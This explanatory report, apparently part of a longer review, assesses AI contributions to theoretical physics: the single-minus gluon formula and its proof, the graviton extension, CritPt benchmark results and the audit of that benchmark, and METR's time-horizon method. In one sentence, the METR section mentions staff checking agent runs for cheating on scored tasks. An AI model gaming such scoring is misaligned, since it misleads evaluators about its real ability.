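Altman's claim about physics rests mainly on the gluon formula, which gives a scattering amplitude that was zero according to textbooks. The formula appeared on 12 February 2026 in a preprint, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. The authors were Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study, Alexandru Lupsasca of Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, David Skinner of Cambridge, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, and Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI.

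### Gluons and the Parke–Taylor formula

Gluons bind quarks inside protons and neutrons. Each gluon's spin points either along its direction of travel (positive helicity) or against it (negative helicity). Experimenters at particle colliders cannot choose the helicities, so physicists calculate an amplitude for every combination and combine the results.

Nobody knows how to calculate these amplitudes exactly, so physicists approximate them with Feynman diagrams, in which lines represent particles and junctions represent interactions. A tree-level calculation uses only the diagrams without closed loops, which are the easiest to compute and supply most of the answer. Krys, who wrote a doctoral thesis on amplitudes of this kind, says in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that the Large Hadron Collider's measurements are so precise that physicists also need diagrams with one, two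 or even three loops.

Even the number of tree diagrams grows quickly as gluons are added, reaching 220 for six gluons. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that when exactly two gluons have negative helicity, the sum of all the diagrams simplifies to a single fraction, however many gluons have positive helicity.

Their formula uses spinors, which are pairs of numbers. A gluon has no mass, and this makes it possible to split the four components of its momentum into two spinors, λ and λ̃. For gluons i and j, the angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ is the 2 × 2 determinant of their λ spinors, and the square bracket [ij] is the determinant of their λ̃ spinors. If gluons 1 and 2 are the negative ones, the amplitude is, apart from constants,

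⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩ … ⟨n1⟩).

The denominator has one bracket for each pair of neighbouring gluons, so the order of the gluons matters. Gluons carry a kind of charge called colour, which physicists use to split the full amplitude into parts. Each part corresponds to one order of the gluons around a circle, and the formula gives one part at a time.

### Why textbooks gave zero

According to the standard argument, the tree-level amplitude vanishes when only one gluon has negative helicity. The argument relies on counting what each term can contain.

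1. Every gluon brings a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates. The amplitude is a single number, so each term must pair every one of these n vectors either with another polarisation vector or with a momentum.
2. A tree diagram has at most n − 2 junctions where three lines meet. Each of these supplies one momentum, and junctions of four lines supply none. At least two polarisation vectors therefore have no momentum to pair with and must pair with each other.
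3. Physicists have some freedom in choosing the vectors, because many choices give the same amplitude. For a positive gluon i, the vector combines λ̃ᵢ with an arbitrary spinor r and has ⟨ri⟩ in its denominator. If gluon 1 is the negative one, setting r equal to λ₁ puts the same spinor, λ₁, into every polarisation vector. The product of any two vectors then contains ⟨11⟩, which is zero.
4. Every term has at least one such product, so the whole amplitude is zero.

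With four gluons, for example, there are four polarisation vectors and at most two momenta, so two of the vectors are always left over.

Physicists already knew of one exception, the case of three gluons. Conservation of momentum then forces either all the angle brackets or all the square brackets to be zero, and the single-minus amplitude can be nonzero.

### The half-collinear loophole

The third step divides by ⟨1i⟩, so it fails if that bracket is zero. The preprint considers the half-collinear regime, where all the angle brackets are zero but the square brackets are not. The λ spinors then all point the same way, but the λ̃ spinors do not. In this regime, the choice of polarisation vectors that made every term vanish requires dividing by zero. The authors' follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), gives the same explanation for gravitons, the particles of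 gravity.

The half-collinear regime cannot occur in ordinary spacetime, so no collider could produce it. In ordinary spacetime, a gluon's two spinors are complex conjugates of each other, so if ⟨ij⟩ is zero, [ij] is also zero and the two gluons travel in exactly the same direction. To make the brackets independent, physicists must either let momenta be complex numbers or work in Klein space, a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

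Physicists still study such cases because they can reveal structure in a theory that is not visible at ordinary momenta. Theorists also build loop calculations from tree amplitudes, and use the fact that some of them are zero. Krys had relied on the single-minus amplitude being zero in both computer code and hand calculations, and saw no reason to question it.

The textbook result remains correct for nearly all momenta. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, still lists these amplitudes as zero beyond three particles, but adds in a footnote that they are "distributional". This means they are nonzero only on an infinitely thin slice of the possible momenta, which a random choice of momenta has zero probability of hitting.

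### Four gluons, worked through

On this slice, the amplitude is a standard factor multiplied by a number A, which contains everything specific to the collision. A depends only on the λ̃ spinors, and only through the signs of brackets. If sg₁₂ stands for the sign of [12], which is +1 or −1, then for four gluons

A(1234) = ½ (sg₂₃ · sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ · sg₃₄).

The two terms come from the two tree diagrams this order allows. In one, gluons 2 and 3 meet, and gluons 4 and 1 meet. In the other, gluons 1 and 2 meet, and gluons 3 and 4 meet.

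Suppose the three positive gluons a, b and c have the λ̃ spinors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). Conservation of momentum requires all four spinors to add up to zero (after rescaling the λ spinors to be equal), so the negative gluon, 1, has (−3, −4). The bracket of b and c is

[bc] = 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2,

and the others are [ab] = 1, [ac] = 3, [1a] = 4, [1b] = 1 and [1c] = −5. Swapping the two gluons in a bracket reverses its sign.

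| Order | sg₂₃ · sg₄₁ | sg₁₂ · sg₃₄ | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1abc | [ab] and [c1]: (+)(+) = +1 | [1a] and [bc]: (+)(+) = +1 | +1 |
| 1acb | [ac] and [b1]: (+)(−) = −1 | [1a] and [cb]: (+)(−) = −1 | −1 |
| 1bac | [ba] and [c1]: (−)(+) = −1 | [1b] and [ac]: (+)(+) = +1 | 0 |

The three amplitudes add up to zero because of a rule called the U(1) identity. If one gluon had no colour, like a photon, the other gluons would not interact with it, so the amplitudes for all its possible positions must add up to zero. Moving c through the other three gluons gives the orders 1abc, 1acb and 1cab. The last is 1bac in reverse, and reversing the order of four gluons does not change the amplitude.

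The amplitude stays constant until a bracket changes sign, and then it can jump. For example, changing c from (1, 3) to (1, 1.5) changes gluon 1 to (−3, −2.5) and makes [1b] negative. The amplitude for 1acb then jumps from −1 to 0, the amplitude for 1bac jumps from 0 to −1, and the total is still zero.

### From six gluons to any number

With the order of the gluons fixed and only three-line junctions allowed, there are two tree diagrams for four gluons, five for five, fourteen for six and 1,430 for ten. The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the expression for six was so long that they remarked on the need for a more concise one. OpenAI described the growth in complexity as faster than exponential. The later paper *Gluons and Knots* (Guevara, 2026) calls the number of terms exponentially large, which agrees better with the diagram count for a fixed order.

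The expressions become much simpler in a part of the half-collinear regime that the preprint labels R₁. There, in at least one frame of reference, the first component of λ̃ is negative for gluon 1 and positive for all the others, as in the example above. Physically, one gluon comes in and decays into the rest. The six-gluon expression then shrinks to a product of four brackets, and the formula for any number of gluons, equation 39 in the preprint, is

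A(12…n) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻²) × (sg₂,₃ + sg₁,₂) × (sg₃,₄ + sg₁,₂₃) × … × (sgₙ₋₁,ₙ + sg₁,₂…ₙ₋₁).

Here sg₁,₂₃ is the sign of the bracket between gluon 1 and the sum of gluons 2 and 3. Each factor is the sum of two signs, so dividing it by two gives −1, 0 or 1, and the whole amplitude also takes one of these values. The amplitude for ten gluons has eight factors.

One can also apply the formula without working out any brackets. Each outgoing gluon has a slope, which is the second component of its λ̃ spinor divided by the first. In the example, a, b and c have slopes 0, 1 and 3, with an average of 4/3. One goes through the outgoing gluons in order, keeping a running average of their slopes weighted by the first components. The amplitude is non-zero only if every step goes up when the running average is below the final average, and down when it is above. It is then +1 if the number of downward steps is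 even and −1 if it is odd.

Suppose a fifth gluon, d, has the spinor (1, 5). The slopes 0, 1, 3 and 5 have an average of 2.25. For the order 1adbc:

1. The slope starts at 0, below 2.25, so the next step must go up. It does, from 0 to 5.
2. The average is now 2.5, above 2.25, so the next step must go down. It does, from 5 to 1.
3. The average is now 2, so the last step must go up. It does, from 1 to 3.

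There is one downward step, so the amplitude is −1. The order 1abcd gives +1 because every step goes up, as required. The orders 1dabc and 1abdc each have a step in the wrong direction and give 0. These four orders cover every place d can go among the other gluons, and their amplitudes again sum to zero.

The AI's formula covers only region R₁ and the equivalent regions in which a different gluon is incoming. Elsewhere the amplitude can be larger than 1. Guevara later showed that the amplitude is 2 when five λ̃ spinors, drawn as arrows end to end, trace a five-pointed star. The physicists' longer expression covers such cases.

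### The proof

The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method of building the amplitude for many particles out of amplitudes for fewer.

1. In the half-collinear regime, the recursion becomes a sum over all the ways of dividing the outgoing gluons into blocks of neighbours.
2. Each term for a block of two or more gluons contains a factor that depends on how the slopes change along the block. Imagine cutting the block in two at some point. The factor is zero unless, at every possible cut, the step in slope there goes in the opposite direction to the difference between the average slopes on the two sides.
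3. This cannot be true at every cut. At each one, multiply the step by the difference between the averages and by a positive weight. Added up over all the cuts, these products equal the total squared distance of the slopes from their overall average, which is positive. At least one product must therefore be positive, which means that the step and the difference have the same direction.
4. Blocks of two or more gluons therefore contribute nothing. The only term left is the one in which every gluon is a block by itself, and it equals the formula.

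With slopes 0, 1 and 3, for example, the third step has two possible cuts, after a and after b. When all the first components are 1, the weight is the number of gluons on the left times the number on the right, divided by the total, so it is 2/3 for both cuts. At the first cut, the slope rises by 1 and the averages on the two sides are 0 and 2, which differ by 2, so the term is 2/3 × 1 × 2 = 4/3. At the second, the slope rises by 2 and the averages are 1/2 and 3, which differ by 5/2, so the term is 2/3 × 2 × 5/2 = 10/3. The sum is 14/3. The squared distances of the slopes from their mean, 4/3, are 16/9, 1/9 and 25/9, which also add up to 14/3.

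The argument is short given the recursion. It was probably much harder to find than to check, because it applies an identity from statistics to a problem about gluons. Krys could just about understand the proof with serious effort, but could not fully follow the part that shows the factor is zero.

### Who did what

Guevara, Skinner and Strominger suspected that the single-minus amplitude did not always vanish, and Guevara derived a very complicated expression for it, which they could not simplify. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, they gave the expression to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and in Strominger's words "it just fumbled".

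Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, became the first hire of OpenAI's science programme that October and invited Strominger to bring a hard problem to the company. Strominger chose one that he could state clearly but that a concerted effort had failed to solve. Lupsasca expected the AI to fail and thought the failure would help OpenAI improve its models.

The table shows who did each part of the work.

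| Step | Who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the textbook argument fails in the half-collinear regime | The physicists, building on earlier work | Krys, Anthropic |
| Calculating the amplitudes for up to six gluons | The physicists, by hand | OpenAI |
| Finding region R₁, where the expressions simplify | GPT-5.2 Pro and the physicists together | Krys |
| Simplifying the expressions and guessing the general formula | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI |
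| Proving the formula | An internal, scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, in about 12 hours | OpenAI |
| Checking the result and writing the paper | The physicists, in about a week | Harvard Gazette |

Anthropic points out that the preprint traces the physicists' insight to work from 2003 and 2004 by Edward Witten and by Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading specialist at the Institute for Advanced Study, said he had been curious about such processes since he came across them about fifteen years earlier. Some experts evidently knew that something unusual happened in this regime, even though most physicists assumed that the amplitude was zero.

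The internal system proved the formula, and OpenAI reports that it also arrived at the same formula by itself. The proof is much better evidence that the formula is right than the agreement between the two systems. That agreement is not strong evidence, because both systems were versions of GPT-5.2 and could have made the same mistake.

### Whether GPT-5.2 "derived" the result

Lupsasca wrote OpenAI's announcement, titled *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics*. "Derives" is too strong for GPT-5.2 Pro, which guessed a general formula from four worked cases, but the word suits the internal system, which proved the formula. OpenAI made the same distinction directly below the title.

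The phrase "a new result" is also ambiguous, because the paper has two new results. The physicists found that the amplitude can be non-zero, and AI found the short formula for it. Anthropic called the physicists' finding the main result and thought the paper would have been interesting even without the formula, while Krys considered the formula the main result.

Later research mostly supports Anthropic's view. Miller notes only, in a footnote, that the amplitudes are not always zero. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) recovers the four-gluon amplitude, which the physicists had calculated by hand. *Gluons and Knots* starts from the physicists' longer expression and treats region R₁ as a special case. All of these papers could have been written without the AI's formula, although its simplicity may have encouraged people to look for more structure.

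People chose the question, found the loophole and calculated the cases from which GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the pattern. Lupsasca therefore gave AI too much credit when he told the Harvard Gazette that this was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". It would be fairer to call it a human discovery in which AI made and proved a new conjecture.

### How hard it was

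Strominger said he didn't know how hard the AI's part had been: "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day", or maybe never. The best evidence of difficulty is that three experts had the complicated expression by the spring of 2025 and still had no simple form months later. But they may not have worked on it continuously, because Strominger usually works on three or four problems at a time.

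Krys judged the simplification and the proof separately. Simplifying the long expressions took much more than pressing a "Simplify" button in an algebra program, because one has to know which manipulations to apply and in what order. He thought this was PhD student work and would not by itself justify the phrase "novel results in theoretical physics", which Altman also used in New Delhi. The proof impressed him far more. He put his own chance of finding it without strong assistance at less than 5% and guessed that it would take a team of very experienced researchers. Krys knew more than half of the works in the preprint's bibliography, which makes him a useful judge, but he had left the field two years earlier and is probably a better guide to what a recent PhD could do than to what Strominger's team could.

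Arkani-Hamed was more restrained about the AI than about the physics. He welcomed the "strikingly simple expressions" and said that such formulas often lead physicists to deeper structures. But he had long suspected that computers could automate the search for them, and thought this example especially well suited to modern AI tools. He hoped for a general-purpose tool that recognises simple formulas. Such a tool would do much less than an AI physicist, but it would be valuable in his field, where calculations often fill pages with algebra even when the answer fits on one line.

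Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was more enthusiastic. He called the preprint "clearly journal-level research" and said that dialogue between physicists and language models could undoubtedly produce fundamentally new knowledge. His emphasis on dialogue fits the evidence better than Lupsasca's description of a discovery by AI. OpenAI published Arkani-Hamed's and Craig's comments in its own announcement, so they may not be typical of the field. Arkani-Hamed is also named in the preprint's acknowledgments, for discussions.

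Krys also tested whether AI could have found the loophole. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with web search switched off, whether the textbook argument had exceptions, and the model showed no sign of considering unusual momenta. It found the loophole only after he told it that physicists had shown the argument to be wrong for particular momenta and asked which ones, and in what kind of spacetime. This was a very large hint, because the hard part was suspecting that a well-known proof had a gap, and no model did that in his test.

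### The missing prompts

OpenAI did not release the conversations behind the gluon formula, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the models received. This matters most for region R₁. A prompt such as "look for a case in which this simplifies" would have left the discovery to the model, whereas "try one incoming gluon" would have revealed most of it.

The physicists did publish a transcript for the graviton paper. Its prompts were mostly short nudges such as "go ahead", so Krys suspected that they had given little help with the gluon result. But in the graviton conversation they had given GPT-5.2 Pro the complete gluon paper and asked it to extend the method to gravity. With a finished example to follow, the model may have needed far less guidance than it did the first time.

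A one-sentence hint from an expert can also help a model a great deal. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's prompt for problem 6 of First Proof told the model to try "a BSS barrier type argument", a specific proof technique. There is no evidence that anyone gave the internal system such a hint for the gluon proof, and OpenAI's statement that it "spent roughly 12 hours reasoning through the problem" suggests that it worked largely alone. Without a transcript, though, we have only OpenAI's word for how independently it worked.

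### Checking and peer review

The authors confirmed analytically that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion. They also checked it against Weinberg's soft theorem, which says that as one gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude must approach the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. This is easy to see from the formula when that gluon comes last in the order, because removing it removes only the last bracket.

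Later papers agree with the result, but most come from people close to the original team. In *Gluons and Knots*, Guevara reached the values −1, 0 and 1 in region R₁ by a different method that involves counting arrangements of knots. He also found that the amplitude does not jump at many of the places where the physicists' longer expression seems to. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* obtains the four-gluon amplitude from a theory in curved space and confirms that it vanishes for ordinary momenta. However, the initials and grants in its acknowledgements suggest that Strominger co-wrote it. Miller was also writing a paper with Guevara.

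*N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026), by a different group of physicists, extends the work to a more symmetrical version of the theory. It appeared in March, within weeks of the preprint, so at least some specialists outside the team took the result seriously enough to build on it.

In February, Strominger was a Harvard professor visiting OpenAI. By August, *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) listed him as affiliated with both, so his later statements about the company's models carry less weight as an outsider's opinion.

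The gluon paper does not appear to have passed peer review by August 2026. OpenAI said in February that the authors were submitting it for publication, but six months later *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* cited it only as a preprint, while giving journal references for many other papers. A journal may have accepted it since then. A six-month wait is not unusual in theoretical physics and is no reason to doubt the formula. The short proof is also easier for specialists to check than most of the AI results of 2026.

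## Other evidence from theoretical physics

Altman spoke of "novel results" in physics, and OpenAI did have a second one. It said in its gluon announcement that the same team had already extended the work to gravitons. Physicists had also reported several smaller collaborations with AI. But on CritPt, a test of unpublished research-level physics problems, the best models of early 2026 still failed about nine times in ten.

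### From gluons to gravitons

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* works out the amplitude in the half-collinear regime, where the textbook argument fails for gravitons as it does for gluons. Gravitons have no colour, so their order doesn't matter. For four of them the amplitude, apart from a standard factor, is

M = ½ (|[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]|).

For the four particles in the gluon example, the products of their brackets are 5, 3 and 8, so M is 8. Unlike the gluon amplitude, this one depends on the sizes of the brackets and not just their signs, so it changes continuously with the momenta.

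The full expression for five gravitons already has 44 terms. It simplifies when one graviton comes in and only one of the outgoing gravitons has a slope above the average. The example qualifies because a, b and c have slopes 0, 1 and 3, which average 4/3, so only c is above the average. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Draw every tree that links the outgoing gravitons. For three gravitons there are three trees, with two links each.
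2. Keep only the trees in which slopes rise along every path towards the steepest graviton, c. Two trees remain. In one, a links to b and b links to c. In the other, a and b both link directly to c.
3. Multiply the sizes of the brackets along each tree's links, and add the results: 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.
4. Each graviton chooses its steeper neighbour independently of the others, so the sum is also a product. Graviton a contributes 1 + 3 = 4 and b contributes 2, which again gives 8.

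For ten gravitons, 40,320 trees remain after the second step, but the product has only eight factors. The general tool for such sums is the directed matrix-tree theorem, which turns a sum over trees into a determinant.

GPT-5.2 Pro chose that theorem, according to OpenAI's post *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026). Working from the finished gluon paper, the model solved the problem and wrote a preliminary draft of the graviton paper. OpenAI published the result on 4 March, three weeks after the gluon preprint, and said that much of that time was spent checking the work and writing it up. The post credits only GPT-5.2 Pro, but the paper says that an internal model also "played a significant role at all stages".

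The graviton proof closely follows the gluon proof until the last step, which uses the matrix-tree theorem. Physicists already used sums over trees for the better-known graviton amplitudes with two negative helicities, so a specialist might well have tried the same approach. The graviton paper is good evidence that a model can apply a method already worked out in one theory to a related one. It is weaker evidence that a model can find a new direction, since the physicists supplied both the question and a solved example.

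As with the gluon formula, researchers connected to the original work have produced much of the follow-up, including the August paper that derives graviton amplitudes from matrix theory.

### Earlier reports of AI in physics

OpenAI's case studies of November 2025 include a test by Lupsasca, who worked on both amplitude papers. In June 2025 he had posted a paper that used hidden symmetries of an equation for fields around a black hole to explain why black holes have no "Love numbers", which measure how far an object deforms in another object's gravity. He asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries, and it failed. He then gave it the easier flat-space version, which it solved, and when he returned to the black hole problem it found the right answer. This was a rediscovery, and GPT-5 Pro succeeded only after an expert had chosen the right warm-up problem.

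Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, credited GPT-5 with the main idea of a paper in *Physics Letters B*. The paper is about whether the equations of quantum mechanics could be made nonlinear without contradicting relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so a consistent theory must give the same predictions however one divides spacetime into moments. GPT-5 proposed testing this with a formulation of quantum theory from the 1940s. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the test addressed a different question from the paper's. If he is right, the episode resembles the First Proof answers that failed on a plausible but false step. Publication in a journal therefore doesn't establish that the idea was good.

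Matthew Schwartz of Harvard treated Claude more like a graduate student, in a project that led to a paper in January 2026. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how evenly the particles from a collision spread out. Three particles whose momenta add up to zero must move in a single plane, which limits C to at most 3/4. The simplest calculation therefore stops abruptly at 3/4, and the next corrections become infinite there. Physicists fix this by adding up the largest terms from every order of the approximation, a long but well-understood procedure.

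In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, Schwartz wrote that fully automated science was probably not far off, but that he was not convinced AI could skip the intermediate steps. He suggested that language models might need to go to graduate school first.

### CritPt

These reports all describe problems that an expert picked, and usually only the successes are published. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) avoids both difficulties. It presents 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists contributed, based on their own research in fields from condensed matter to biophysics. Some challenges adapt a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and others fill in steps that a paper left out. The physicists compared the difficulty to that of a warm-up project for a junior graduate student.

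CritPt grades only final answers. To prevent lucky guesses, the answers are long decimals, complicated expressions or working Python functions rather than values common in physics, such as 0, ½ or π. One challenge is public, and a grading server holds the answers to the other 70. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

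GPT-5 averaged 5.7% in the original tests, and 12.6% with a code interpreter and web search. It did better on the 190 smaller tasks that Zhu and colleagues had created by dividing up the challenges. In November 2025 The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had set a new best score of 9.1%.

AristoAiStack's *GPT-5.2 Solved a 15-Year Physics Mystery — Then Scored 0%*, a blog post published soon after the gluon announcement, made the contrast look even starker. The 0% score almost certainly understates the model's ability. In early 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs the public leaderboard, ranked GPT-5.2 first with 11.6%. The post also lists fourteen authors for the gluon paper instead of five, and wrongly credits GPT-5.2 with finding the half-collinear loophole.

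The top score on the original test has since tripled, to 35.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. That still seems low for models that were by then helping to solve famous problems in mathematics, but an audit in September 2026 suggests that flaws in the test explain much of the shortfall.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 56 of the challenges by physicists, mostly from Yale. They worked out their own answers, because the official ones were private, and fixed questions that lacked necessary information. For example, one challenge asked for the energy of a grid of interacting spins without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The physicists kept 54 challenges and tested the models again.

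| Model | Original test | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7% | – |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had tools in the audit but not on the leaderboard, and the auditors left out some challenges because they lacked suitable experts. Tools cannot explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score tripled without them. The repairs to the questions cannot explain it all either, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the audited challenges before anyone changed their wording. Most of the gap must come from differences in the answers, the marking and the test conditions. CritPt's creators have also issued a revised version, which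 lets models run code. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now uses its 40 hardest problems.

Some failures were real mistakes by the model. One question, from another of the six tests that Ansari and colleagues audited, asked for the sum of three numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out the numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals instead. On another question, it applied an argument about a projectile's centre of mass to fragments that might land at different times.

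### How a model can find a formula and fail the test

If the marking understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability so badly, it probably understated GPT-5.2's too. But even a perfectly marked test would measure something different from what the gluon work involved.

Strominger's gluon problem turned out to have a very simple answer, and the skill that helped most was seeing a pattern in a few worked cases. CritPt's creators tried to make much the same skill useless by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess. A model must also do well across eleven fields to score highly on CritPt, while a research team needs only one problem that suits the model.

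The physicists had also done much of the work on the gluon problem beforehand. In CritPt's terms, they gave GPT-5.2 Pro a challenge with several of its smaller tasks already completed, and models had always performed better on such tasks than on whole challenges.

Repeated attempts also matter more in research than in a test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a certain problem each time it tries. Its average score on that problem will be 10% however often it tries, but the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

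1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

A team can use that one success if they can recognise it, and the gluon formula was easy to check against known rules. Scaffolds can also help. On the original CritPt, Hugging Face's *physics-intern* scaffold raised the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 from 8% to 21.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.4% with it.

The low CritPt scores were therefore compatible with Altman's claim that AI could "derive novel results in theoretical physics", but they showed that a physicist could not give the models of February 2026 an arbitrary research calculation and expect the right answer.

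### Physics since March 2026

By October, that had changed for calculations with a definite answer. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for small, unpublished results that would each take a leading specialist about a day. Raju says in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) that models solved about 60% of these problems in preliminary tests reported in September. GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90% of the full set of 50.

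When Raju's team showed Astra the official solutions to the problems it had apparently missed, it replied that those solutions were wrong. It was right in all but one case, so its final score was 49 out of 50. Astra was given a single prompt per problem, and the average cost was under $3 per correct answer. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day. Raju does not plan a second version of the test because, he said, "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do".

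Physicists are also using AI in their ordinary research. Among leading theorists, Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena acknowledged OpenAI's models in two papers this year. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated in ten hours the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. According to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), submissions to the main preprint section for high-energy theory have risen by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. This increase does not necessarily mean that physicists are making more discoveries.

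AI has produced fewer and smaller new results in theoretical physics than in mathematics. In March, Michael Brenner, Vincent Cohen-Addad and David Woodruff used a system built around Google's Gemini Deep Think to find exact formulas for the gravitational waves from cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. GPT-5 had only partly solved that problem in OpenAI's case studies. *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* (Dumé, 2026) describes another success in August. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI included physics in a further set of results that October.

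The most ambitious result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but nobody had shown that its equations define a mathematically consistent quantum theory. OpenAI said it had solved half of this existence problem, which critics called an exaggeration. Anthropic said that Claude had settled an open question about black holes. 虎嗅网 reports that the evidence for these results is either a Lean proof or an independent recalculation. The Yang–Mills work, like the proofs about fluid flow, is mathematics about a physical theory, and it adds nothing to what physicists know about how gluons behave in experiments.

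Ansari and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of the two subjects. They gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of AI agents that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. The sample is small, and the trial predates GPT-6 Astra's results on Raju's test, but the result is consistent with the published record. As of early December 2026, 虎嗅网 could find no major discovery in physics led by AI.

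AI has therefore advanced as far in physics as in mathematics at calculation, but not at solving open problems. One likely reason is that many open problems in physics are not yet precise questions, so researchers must first decide what to assume and what would count as an answer. Another is that only experiment can show that a physical theory describes the world, whereas a Lean proof can settle a mathematical conjecture. AI could produce many consistent theories of quantum gravity, but testing them directly would take machines far beyond anything people can build today.

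## Measured rates of progress

Altman's forecast depended on AI systems continuing "to improve at this pace". The results in mathematics and physics are dated milestones, but the dates alone don't establish a pace, because nobody knows how much improvement separates one milestone from the next.

### Why the milestones give no growth rate

School contests, Olympiads, research lemmas and famous open problems form a rough order of difficulty. If AI reached the level of school contests by February 2025, it reached Olympiads in July 2025, research lemmas in February 2026 and famous open problems in May 2026, with the unit distance disproof. Whether progress was speeding up depends on how much harder each level is than the one before, which the ranking doesn't specify.

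| Numbers for the four levels | February–July 2025 | July 2025–February 2026 | February–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.2 a month | 0.14 a month | 0.33 a month |
| 1, 2, 10, 100 | 0.2 a month | 1.1 a month | 30 a month |
| 1, 10, 12, 13 | 1.8 a month | 0.29 a month | 0.33 a month |

Progress looks fairly steady in the first row, explosive in the second, and sharply slower in the third. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that any claim about the speed of AI progress needs an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size, as degrees Celsius are. He thinks AI capability has no such scale, and Altman's milestones clearly do not form one. A measure in meaningful units can still answer a narrower question, such as how long a task AI can complete.

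Success rates also varied across the milestones. AI solved five of six Olympiad problems and at least five of the ten First Proof research lemmas, but made progress on only about 9% of the problems in OpenAI's October release. The order of the milestones is not a reliable guide to their difficulty, because some neglected Erdős problems were probably easier than most of the First Proof lemmas.

### How METR measures a time horizon

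METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, holds the success rate constant and measures difficulty in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

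1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure.
2. An AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task. A program scores them, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve relating the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

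   ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are even at 4 hours, 2 to 1 at 2 hours and 4 to 1 at 1 hour, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour.

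A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, rather than as a single thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

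The method works only if the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts this well for METR's software tasks overall, but METR's own researchers found only a weak link for tasks about understanding videos. In First Proof's June round, the time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it, so the method may also suit mathematical research poorly.

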